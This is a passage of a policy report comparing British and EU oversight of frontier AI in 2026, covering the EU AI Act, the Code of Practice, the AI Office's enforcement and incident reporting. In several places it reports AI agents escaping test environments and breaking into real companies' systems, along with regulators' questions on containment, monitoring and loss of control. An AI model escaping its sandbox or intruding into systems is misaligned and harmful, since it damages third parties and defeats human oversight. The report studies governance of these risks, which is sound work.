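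The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 contained no AI bill. DLA Piper (2026) counted 35 planned bills, several of which touched on AI or data. One of them, the regulating for growth bill, would let companies try out new products under supervision with some rules relaxed. Kendall had told MPs five months earlier not to expect a general AI bill. The possible challenge to Starmer's leadership at the time of the speech gave him a reason to avoid new fights, but it therefore cannot be the main explanation for the bill's absence.

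### The Lords ask for an explanation

On 4 June 2026 Lord Holmes opened a one-hour debate in the Lords on the case for a cross-sector AI bill (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Most speakers wanted some new law but disagreed on what it should do. Lord Thomas of Cwmgiedd, a former judge, wanted a single set of principles for all AI and preferably a single regulator. The Conservative Lord Harper wanted a short act telling existing regulators to apply common principles. Lord Black, who chairs the News Media Association, wanted the government to enforce copyright.

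The Labour peer Lord Watson asked why the government had dropped the binding rules it promised for developers of the most powerful models "in favour of a weaker approach". Anthropic had withheld Claude Mythos from general release because of what it could do, Watson said, but a company more interested in profit might not. The Conservative Lord Young of Acton disagreed. Anthropic had referred Mythos to AISI without any legal duty to do so, which suggested to him that companies already have a commercial incentive to take safety seriously. He also warned that regulation would burden one of the few growing sectors of the economy and favour large companies that can afford compliance departments.

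Young's example shows that voluntary testing can work with a willing company. Watson was concerned about unwilling companies, and the Mythos case provides no evidence about those.

Another Labour peer, Baroness Alexander of Cleveden, asked Lloyd when the consultation would start and whether the government would require high-risk AI to be tested before deployment, "as the US has now done". President Trump's order that week had in fact set up a voluntary framework. A later speaker, Lord Taylor of Warwick, urged Britain to go further by making its own version mandatory.

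Lloyd did not answer either of Alexander's questions in her speech. She praised AISI's work and repeated that most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use. Harper complained that he had still not heard why the government had changed its mind. Lloyd replied that regulation belongs at the point of use because AI is a general-purpose technology with many applications, and because regulators understand the risks, consumers and competition in their own sectors.

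This is the fullest reason any minister gave for the change, though Lloyd was answering a different question from the one Watson had asked. She explained why she did not want a cross-sector law, which is how Harper had described the original commitment, but the manifesto had promised rules for a few developers. In April 2025, Vallance had said that sector regulators should deal with the uses of AI and that the bill should therefore cover only the most advanced systems. The government held both views at once for months, so its belief in regulation at the point of use cannot by itself explain why it gave up on the bill.

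Holmes then asked what happens in a field that has no competent regulator. Lloyd said that consistency was not always the most important principle and that regulators had to weigh their own objectives, such as growth or consumer protection. She did not name a regulator for the developers of frontier models, and Britain does not have one. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, had already described the pledge as "a manifesto commitment abandoned without explanation". The minister's reply did little to explain what had happened to the pledge as it applied to developers.

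### The lapsed plan and the change of prime minister

Ministers may have been less settled in private. The *Guardian* reported on 18 September 2026 that the government had explored compulsory pre-release tests during Starmer's last months in office, but that the plan had lapsed. If so, at about the time ministers were publicly defending regulation at the point of use, officials were working on something close to the original promise and in some ways stronger than Kyle's version of it. This is plausible because governments seldom announce policies they have not agreed on. It would also fit Narayan's evidence to the Business and Trade Committee on 8 July, when the minister declined to rule out putting AISI on a statutory footing.

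The timing suggests that the plan lapsed because Starmer lost office. But it was still exploratory and might have failed under him too. The objections that had delayed the bill since 2024 remained.

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) reported that he put the cost of living, regional devolution and social care first, whereas Starmer had hoped that AI would drive economic growth. Burnham still changed technology policy at once, scrapping the planned digital identity scheme and abolishing the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. This spread responsibility for technology across government, and the experts Ball cites disagreed about the result.

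The department's abolition drew criticism on the day of the reshuffle, 21 July (Koopman, 2026, *'Phenomenal waste of time'*). The next day, peers used an urgent question to press the government on its funding and strategy for AI and science (Saran, 2026, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*). The reorganisation was still unfinished in September, when ministers admitted that parts of the old department had not been reassigned (Koopman, 2026, *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*). In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described the government as still struggling to agree how far AI rules should go.

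Splitting up a department makes it harder to prepare a bill, because officials change jobs and ministers have to settle who is in charge. But Narayan, who in a junior post under Starmer had defended regulation at the point of use, remained the minister for AI policy.

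## What does the EU AI Act require of frontier developers, and how is it enforced?

The companies Labour had promised to regulate became subject to binding rules in the EU while British ministers were putting off a bill. Since 2 August 2025, any company that places a new general-purpose model on the EU market has had to document it. Article 2 of the Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also covers developers based outside the EU if they place a model on its market.

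The Act lets a developer release an AI model without a licence or prior approval from the EU. The developer judges the risks itself, keeps records of how it did so, and shares some of those records with the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

### What the digital omnibus changed

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the digital omnibus, entered into force six days before the Commission's enforcement powers began. It amends three EU regulations, including the Act. Its best-known effect is to delay the rules for high-risk AI systems. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide, the delay is 16 months for sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants, and 12 months for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

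In the preamble, the legislators conceded that the compliance burden had been "heavier than expected". They attributed this to delays in preparing technical standards and to governments' slowness in setting up national authorities. Neither problem has much to do with frontier models, which the AI Office supervises directly.

The omnibus left the main duties of general-purpose model developers in place. While it was still under negotiation, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted that the proposed delay would not directly affect the AI Office's powers over these developers. The omnibus did weaken one rule already in force, though it was never an important one for the safety of frontier models. Since February 2025 companies had had to ensure that staff working with AI understood it well enough, and now they need only take measures to support that understanding.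 The independent guide's statement that "nothing already in force was rolled back" is therefore not quite right.

Two of the amendments tightened the law, and both can affect frontier developers. From 2 December 2026, the Act bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reported. The ban covers systems built for this purpose and systems that foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material because their developers have not taken reasonable precautions.

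The other amendment gives the AI Office sole responsibility for supervising products that a company builds on its own model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. OpenAI therefore now deals with one supervisor for both the model and the chatbot, instead of also dealing with up to 27 national authorities for the chatbot.

### Duties for every general-purpose model

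Article 53 of the Act applies to all general-purpose models, including those with no unusual dangers. Under the rough test in the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single calculations, such as one addition or multiplication) to train and can generate text, speech, images or video.

The developer must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and hand it over if the AI Office asks. It must also give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand the model's abilities and limits. Without that information, a company that used the model to sort insurance claims, for instance, would have trouble meeting its own duties under the Act.

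The other two duties concern training data. The developer needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which lets rights holders opt their works out of text and data mining. It must also publish a summary of its training content, using the AI Office's template. When the Commission began to enforce the rules in August 2026, many developers had published only cursory information about their training content or none, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

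Developers of free and open-source models with public parameters do not have to provide the two sets of documentation, partly because outsiders can examine the model. They still need a copyright policy and a training summary. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

Models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The extra time matters less for frontier models than for others, because companies replace them so often that few of the models at the frontier in mid-2025 will still be there two years later.

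### When does a model count as a systemic risk?

The Act's stricter duties apply only to general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning models advanced enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this category if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a threshold meant to identify these models early, ideally before anyone can test them.

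A developer can estimate this figure by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of training tokens and then by six. Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. The factor of six is used because, for each parameter and each token, the computer performs about two operations to make a prediction and about four to work out and apply the correction.

Consider a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

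6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

This model is well above the threshold, which it would have crossed after about 4.2 trillion tokens, little more than a quarter of the way through its training. Developers know the planned size of a training run in advance, so they can usually predict that a model will qualify. Article 52 requires them to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing this. The AI Office may therefore learn of a powerful model months before its release.

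Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the estimate counts only those. A model with a trillion parameters, of which 40 billion are active at a time, would need only 3.6 × 10^24 operations, about a third of the threshold, to train on the same 15 trillion tokens. It could still be very capable. The count should include all stages of training, but it leaves out computation during use, which also makes models more capable by letting them reason for longer.

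Training compute is therefore a convenient first filter but a poor measure of danger. The Act lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or reach are comparable to those of models above it, and a panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to models that may qualify. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model does not pose a systemic risk, but it bears the burden of proof. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new Act.

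### Extra duties for the most capable models

Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk. The developer must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, and must record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. The fourth duty is to protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack, since someone who steals a model can run it without its safeguards.

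The article sets out these broad duties in only a few sentences. It does not specify which tests to run, how much risk is too much, or what counts as "undue delay". Engineers can hardly work from it, and a regulator would struggle to prove a breach.

### The Code of Practice

The Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, supplies most of the missing detail. Independent experts wrote it for the Commission after consulting about a thousand companies, researchers and campaign groups. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for developers of all general-purpose models, and its chapter on safety and security is only for developers of models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary and gives developers a recognised way to show that they are complying with the Act. Developers that do not sign must show compliance by other adequate means.

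Under the safety and security chapter, each signatory writes a framework, a standing document on how it will manage the risks of its models. The framework must cover at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; hacking; and harmful manipulation of people. For each danger, the signatory defines tiers of risk, usually by what a model can do, and decides which safeguards each tier requires. It promises to go ahead with a model only if the risks are acceptable by these criteria. It sends the AI Office the unredacted framework within five business days of completing it.

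This is close to what 16 companies pledged at the Seoul summit in 2024, and companies still choose their own thresholds. Nobody could check whether they kept the Seoul pledges, but the AI Office can now compare each company's conduct with its framework.

The company also writes a report on each model. This model report describes the model and how it should behave, the evaluation results, the safeguards, and the reasons for considering the remaining risks acceptable. It must also state the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. For its most capable models, the company must update the report at least every six months, or sooner if something important changes, such as a jump in the model's abilities.

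The AI Office gets the model report by the time the model goes on sale. It can accept the full report up to 15 business days late if the company acts in good faith and provides an interim version. Officials may well be reading about a model that millions of people already use. The Code thus makes companies write down their reasoning before a release, but it does not give the AI Office time to challenge it before the model is released.

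The Code also requires evaluations by qualified outsiders in addition to the company's own. A company can do without them if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it looked for suitable evaluators early enough and could not find any. The second exception is understandable, as few organisations can test a frontier model for biological risks, but it could become an easy excuse unless the AI Office checks closely how companies searched.

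For serious incidents, the Code replaces "without undue delay" with fixed deadlines:

| Incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's parameters | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

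Until the incident is resolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks, and a final report is due within 60 days after that. The deadlines for the first report run from when the company learns, or has good reason to think, that its model was involved. This is fair to the company, but the rule works only for incidents that someone notices. Anthropic did not discover its models' April intrusion until July. If the intrusion counts as a serious cybersecurity breach, the five-day deadline would have started only in July.

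### Who signed the Code?

About two dozen companies were on the Commission's first list of signatories to the Code in August 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Mistral, the leading French developer. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it complies with the rules on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list either.

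Companies can join the Code later, and in 2026 the European Commission reported that "most of the relevant providers" had signed and were implementing it. The Commission also has a separate code on labelling AI-generated content, which has more than 180 signatories, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Signing the labelling code does not commit a company to anything on the safety of frontier models.

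Meta refused to sign the Code, but all its duties under the Act still apply. It lacks the Commission's ready-made way of showing compliance, and the Commission warned in its guidelines that companies outside the Code could expect more requests for information. If the Commission fines a company, it must take into account any commitments the company made under the Code. Signatories still face scrutiny. OpenAI and Anthropic, which both signed, have received questions about their compliance, as has Meta, according to MLex reporting cited in an interview by Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*.

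### What can the AI Office do?

If informal talks are not enough, Article 91 lets the Commission formally request documents and information. A company that refuses can be fined for the refusal alone, as The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* noted. According to Euractiv, if a request goes unanswered, the Commission must send a second one before it can impose such a fine.

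Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so if the information it has received is insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. The company must then provide access, which can extend to the source code. The office does not need the company's consent, but it must first consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states.

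Under Article 93, the Commission can tell a company to comply with its duties, or to reduce a risk if an evaluation has given serious and well-founded cause for concern. It can also require the company to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Act calls these "requests", but a company can be fined for ignoring one. A company can often avoid a request by offering commitments of its own, which the Commission can make binding.

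Withdrawal is an effective remedy for a model that runs on the developer's own computers, because the developer can switch off access. It is much less effective for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, because the developer can take down the official copy but not the copies others have already made.

The final means of enforcement is a fine, which under Article 101 can be up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm bulletin WSGR Data Advisor (2026). The 3% limit is higher for companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. A start-up with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to €15 million, even though 3% of its turnover is only €3 million.

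The maximum fine is based on turnover rather than profit, so a company that loses money can still face a large fine. When setting the amount, which can be lower than the maximum, the Commission must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. It must also show that the company acted intentionally or negligently. The company can reply to the accusations before it is fined and can challenge the fine at the Court of Justice of the EU.

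### What has the AI Office done since August 2026?

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after gaining the power to do so. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, describes the earlier supervision as very cooperative. The AI Office now expected developers to have their documentation ready. The letters were titled "Simple request for information", which Mätzler considers a little misleading.

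Press reports differ on which companies were asked about safety. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received questions about safety, security and training. Euractiv reported that the 30 or so companies were asked about copyright, and that only some of the most advanced developers had to answer questions about safety. Mätzler's account supports Euractiv's, since it mentions additional questions on Article 55 for developers of models with systemic risk.

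The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Euractiv that the safety questions covered how companies prevent people, or AI, from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor the use of a model after release. She said some developers did not receive the questions because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

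In October it emerged that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. The dpa-AFX news report *KI-Angriffe* (2026) linked the requests to the summer's hacking incidents. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient. The topics Virkkunen listed in October match those of August, so these were probably the same requests. One question was whether the companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

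The Commission also consulted its Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts. The European Commission reported that the panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control, whether models are becoming harder to monitor, and AI that improves itself. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), another summary of the Euronews report, the experts warned that leading companies were investing in ever more powerful models without adequate safety and security, and that many incidents might go unreported.

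In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, according to a Rapporteur article cited in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are technically harder to monitor.

Everything the Commission has disclosed so far therefore belongs to the first stage of enforcement. An open letter summarised in the same newsletter urged EU leaders to follow the information requests with evaluations, market removal and fines, which suggests that none of these had happened by late November. Four months is a short time for a new regulator, and it makes sense to ask questions before imposing penalties. But the AI Office had already been talking to these companies for a year, and frontier companies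 can release several new models in the time a formal investigation takes.

### Does the Act apply to accidents during testing?

The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, and the summer's OpenAI and Anthropic incidents happened during tests. In September Google disclosed a similar case, in which a Gemini model got into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. Soares (2026) reported in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that legal experts were questioning how far the EU's powers extend in such cases.

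According to Bot Mutiny, Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). He thinks the legislators never considered escaping agents, and that it would be a stretch to treat an agent as having been put into service because it broke out of a test.

An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. It believes the Hugging Face case meets this condition because the company operates worldwide and the incident affected customers in the EU.

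The Commission's reading is sensible, since an attack by an escaped model can do the same damage as one by a model on sale. The wording of the Act supports it less clearly, because the Act exempts activity before a model is placed on the market, and an accidental escape does not obviously count as placing it there. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that exception seems to have been written for deliberate trials outside the laboratory.

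The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires developers to deal with risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. This duty still applies only to developers of models that the Act covers, so it does not settle what happens with a prototype that never goes on sale. But if a model involved in a test was already available in the EU, its developer could not easily rely on an exemption for activity before release. The Commission could also ask what an incident with a prototype reveals about the company's safety practices for models it does sell. The first requests seem to take this approach, as they concern security, outside evaluation and monitoring in general.

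Only a court can settle the question, and nobody has brought a case yet. For now, the Act clearly covers models that companies release, but its coverage of what they do with models beforehand is less clear. Internal deployment, when a company uses a model for its own work, falls somewhere in between. According to the preamble to the original Act, models used purely for internal processes can be exempt from the duties in some circumstances, but those with systemic risk should always be subject to them. The preamble guides interpretation but is not binding. According to Jahangir, scientific advisers were calling in October for stronger oversight of models developed for internal use.

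### Is the Act too heavy?

Technology companies have complained about the Act since before its rules for general-purpose models applied. Digital Watch's *EU AI Act begins as tech firms push back* reported their resistance in 2025, along with the opposite complaint from the creative industries, which thought the EU was implementing the Act badly. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause, arguing that overlapping and unclear rules were holding Europe back in AI.

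The Commission refused to pause the Act's timetable, and the duties for general-purpose models began on time that August. Three months later it proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems. So the companies got much of what they wanted on the uses of AI, but not on the models themselves. Mistral, which had signed the letter, also signed the Code.

Virkkunen's reply to such criticism is that good regulation builds the trust innovation depends on, according to a Politico report cited in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). That is plausible but hard to demonstrate. A more concrete reply for frontier developers is that the heaviest duties fall on a few companies that can afford to train very large models, most of which had already published safety frameworks and begun testing for dangerous abilities. For them, much of the Code means doing what they had already said they would do,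 but more carefully and under supervision.

A company has to prepare reports, find outside evaluators and answer the Commission's questions, and it faces legal risk if it gets something wrong.

### Is it too weakly enforced?

Since the summer, the louder criticism has come from people who want more enforcement. Brando Benifei, an Italian MEP who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face intrusion from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai. But in a report carried by Euronext, Commission officials told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission of their incidents before making them public. If so, Benifei's complaint is really that the Commission did not share the information.

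Axel Voss, a German conservative from the same party as Commission president Ursula von der Leyen, has also criticised the enforcement. In Jahangir's interview, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter AI rules, said Voss was unhappy that companies were not doing enough to avoid losing control of their models.

The EU says the Act is powerful enough because it forces companies to assess and reduce risks under threat of massive fines or even bans, as AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026) reported. This does not fully answer Voss's criticism, which is about how the Commission uses its powers rather than how strong they are in law.

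Staffing is part of the problem. In a written reply to an MEP earlier in 2026, Virkkunen said the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Shortly before the enforcement powers began, Stan counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models (*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). According to Lawfare, the think tank Pour Demain has recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone.

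The AI Office can draw on outside help. It has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser, and it can pay independent experts to evaluate models. The 60 members of the Scientific Panel add expertise, but most have full-time jobs elsewhere. The Office still needs staff who can read long model reports from several companies and check the claims in them, and do so again with every major release.

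In the November open letter, Pour Demain and two other organisations, supported by several MEPs and researchers, point out that the most demanding duties depend largely on what companies declare about themselves, such as how much computing power they used or how a model performed in a test. The signatories want the EU to build its own capacity to verify these claims. Article 92 already gives the AI Office the legal power to do so, but the office lacks the people, the equipment and perhaps the willingness to use it.

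It has also opened channels for information that companies do not volunteer. Staff can report violations securely through a whistleblower tool, and businesses that build products on a model can complain about its developer. These could be more useful than another questionnaire, because employees may know of incidents their company has not reported.

If an escaped agent damaged someone's systems, a fine would not compensate them. The Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to claim damages for harm caused by AI, so victims now have to rely on other laws. Benifei and some other MEPs want the EU to try again to pass such a law.

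## How would the same model be treated in London and in Brussels?

A hypothetical American company has offices in London and Dublin and sells its models in both Britain and the EU. It has signed the Code of Practice and has a voluntary agreement with AISI. It is about to train a new flagship model, well above the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

### Training and internal use

While the model is in training, Britain has no special rules for the company. Its researchers may tell AISI about the model, but the company doesn't have to disclose it. In the EU, the company must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the training will pass the threshold. As a signatory of the Code, it has also promised to assess risks throughout development and to continue only if it finds them acceptable (Pistillo, 2025, *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*). Neither Britain nor the EU has to approve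 the training, which takes place in the United States.

The company then lets its own engineers use the model, perhaps for months. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. Britain has no rules on internal use either. Lawyers disagree about how far the EU's rules apply to it, mainly because the Act's duties for general-purpose models start when a model goes on the market.

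### The weeks before release

British officials may now get their best chance to examine the model. If the company agrees, AISI can test it for days or weeks, possibly with the filters off, and report any weaknesses to the company, but AISI cannot delay the launch.

Under EU law the company has much more to do, but it does most of the work without officials present. It must evaluate the model, reduce the systemic risks, write its model report and, normally, bring in outside evaluators. The AI Office gets the report by launch day or, in some cases, up to three weeks later. No EU official has to test the model or approve its release.

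On launch day, a tester in London may know the model better than anyone in Brussels but have no power over it. Three weeks later, the AI Office may have the full report and the power to act on it, but by then millions of people may be using the model. The EU is stricter in that it can fine companies that break its rules, while Britain can examine a model more closely before release if the company allows it.

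### Release, and a serious incident

Once the model is on sale in Britain, general laws apply to it, such as those on data protection and equality. Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February that these laws apply to AI as they do to any other statistical method. The minister acknowledged that the Online Safety Act did not cover chatbots that neither search the web live nor connect users with each other, and said the government was seeking powers to close this gap. The committee's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published in September, called the legal landscape "patchy and confused". It found that no single body co-ordinates the regulation of AI, and that developers are too free to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. If a hospital's chatbot gave dangerous advice, a British regulator could investigate the hospital, but Britain has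 no regulator that supervises the developer of the underlying model, as the AI Office does in the EU.

Suppose that three months later the model, working as an agent for a customer, breaks into a power company's network and permanently disables part of it. Under the Code, the developer must send the AI Office a first report within two days of learning that its model was involved. Britain does not require the developer to tell AISI. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the science committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, asked Narayan in September what reporting requirements covered incidents like the Hugging Face intrusion and whether they were adequate. In July 2025 only China and the EU required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

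The EU's duty to report serious incidents also has weaknesses. In September a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had not filed a formal report on the RubyGems security incident, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* noted that the Act does not make entirely clear how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Hugging Face intrusion was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The Commission has at least tried to make reporting less frightening. Its template makes clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

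For the imaginary company, the two systems compare as follows:

| Stage | Place | What must the company do? | Which officials may look? | Who can stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Britain | Nothing specific to frontier models | AISI, if the company agrees | The company |
| Training | EU | Notify the Commission and assess risks | AI Office, through the notification and the company's safety framework | The company |
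| Internal use | Britain | Nothing specific to frontier models | AISI, if the company agrees | The company |
| Internal use | EU | Unsettled, but the main duties may apply | AI Office, if the Act applies | The company, and perhaps the Commission |
| Weeks before release | Britain | Nothing specific to frontier models | AISI, if the company agrees | The company |
| Weeks before release | EU | Evaluate the model, reduce risks and write a report | AI Office, usually from launch day | The company, since release needs no approval |
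| After release | Britain | Obey general law | AISI, as a customer or by agreement; regulators in their own fields | Regulators can stop some uses, but nobody can withdraw the model |
| After release | EU | Keep documents and risk assessments up to date | AI Office, with or without consent | The Commission |
| Serious incident | Britain | Obey general law, for instance on leaks of personal data | AISI, if the company agrees; police and regulators | Regulators can stop some uses, but nobody can withdraw the model |
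| Serious incident | EU | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office, with or without consent | The Commission |

### Do British users benefit from the EU's law?

The Act binds any developer that places a model on the EU market, wherever its headquarters are and even if it gives the model away. The American companies that work with AISI also sell in the EU, so they already have these duties, as do some British companies. The Act also covers companies outside the EU if people use their AI's output in the EU, according to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026). A firm in Leeds that uses AI to sort job applications for a French client could be covered.

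British users probably benefit from this. A developer has little reason to build weaker safeguards just for Britain, so if it improves a filter to satisfy the AI Office, users there are likely to get the better filter too. They can also read the summary of training content that the developer must publish. The British government expects a similar effect in machinery. In August the Cabinet Office (2026) wrote that businesses supplying machinery in the UK mostly deal with the EU too, and "will most likely" meet the EU's AI requirements as part of their normal practice.

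But Britain has no control over this protection. British officials have no right to see the model report or the incident reports that a company sends to Brussels, though the company may share them. If the Commission ordered a model withdrawn, the order would cover only the EU market, and the developer could keep selling the model in Britain. A developer could also launch a model in Britain before its EU duties for that model fully applied.

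The Commission considers the Hugging Face intrusion covered by the Act because it affected customers in the EU. An escaped agent that damaged only British systems would not meet that condition.

### Northern Ireland

Northern Ireland could become an exception, because many EU laws on goods still apply there under the Windsor Framework, the post-Brexit agreement on its trade. Irish Legal News' *AI businesses in Northern Ireland facing tougher regulation than rest of UK* reported that the Commission proposed adding the AI Act to these laws, which would need the agreement of a joint EU-UK committee. Irish Legal News' *UK government refuses to be drawn on applying EU AI Act* reported that the British government would not say whether it would agree. The Belfast law firm Tughans' *Emerging AI laws and regulations* notes that the proposal reached the agenda of a specialised committee that oversees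 the Framework.

The AI Act still did not apply in Northern Ireland in August 2026. The Windsor Framework Democratic Scrutiny Committee's *Inquiry into Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explained that only one article of the digital omnibus takes effect there, which amends the EU's machinery rules. The Commission is expected to use that article to introduce requirements similar to the AI Act's by August 2028. They would cover only machines that use AI as a safety component and already need an outside assessment. They might cover a camera system that stops a saw when a hand comes too close, but would not cover a chatbot in the factory's office. A frontier developer therefore has the same duties in Northern Ireland as in Great Britain.

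Thirty members of Northern Ireland's Assembly, from at least two parties, can ask the British government to block an amended EU law under a procedure known as the Stormont Brake. The committee received no responses to its online survey about the machinery article and concluded that the article would not have a significant, lasting impact on everyday life. The AI Act would go through a different procedure because it is a new law, and the British government would normally need a vote in the Assembly with cross-community support before agreeing to add it.

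Adding the Act would probably change little for frontier developers, which must already comply with it elsewhere. The lawyer Barry Scannell called the proposal "arguably more symbolic than strictly necessary" in commercial terms, but warned that local AI businesses could face stricter rules than competitors in the rest of the UK.

### A model used only inside the company

The company might instead never release the model and use it only to develop its successor. This case is becoming more important. On 30 November, Burnham read MPs a passage from a letter in which AISI warned that developers already rely on AI to help create its successors and that this appears to be speeding up their work (*Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, Byrne, 2026). Internal models can also be more capable than public ones. Pistillo cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, that the best internal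 models were about two months ahead on average in early 2026.

In Britain, AISI can examine such a model only if the company lets it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November, lists ten gaps in the country's framework, including insufficient controls on internal deployment, training and containment.

It is unclear whether the AI Act applies. Pistillo argues that it can, based on the difference between a model and a system. A model becomes part of a system when someone adds the software, tools and permissions it needs to do useful work. The Act applies to a system once a company puts it into service, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". But it applies to a general-purpose model only once a company places that model on the market, so at first sight a model that nobody sells is exempt.

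But according to the Act's preamble, a developer that builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service should be considered to have placed the model on the market. A model needs access to code, data and computers to do AI research, so nearly every useful internal deployment would involve such a system. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) also warns companies not to assume that in-house models are exempt.

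The company would have two good objections. First, the Act exempts models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, which could describe a model used only to help build other models. This defence would be weaker if the company's lawyers and accountants used the model too. Second, if only staff in San Francisco use the model, it is hard to see how the company has put it into service in the EU. This objection would be harder to sustain if engineers in Dublin also used it.

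The Act therefore probably covers a flagship model that staff in Dublin use for their daily work, but it may well not cover a prototype that stays with one research team in California, even though the prototype could be more dangerous. California's SB 53 avoids much of this problem by expressly requiring large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use.

### An open-weight model from China

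A Chinese developer that offers an open-weight model to people in the EU can have the same duties as an American one that sells access, because the exemptions for open-source models do not apply to those that pose a systemic risk. If the model was trained with less compute than the threshold, the Commission would first have to designate it as posing a systemic risk.

Enforcement is harder still, because a developer with no staff, assets or paying customers in the EU has little reason to fear a fine. Even if it obeyed an order to withdraw the model, copies already downloaded would remain in use.

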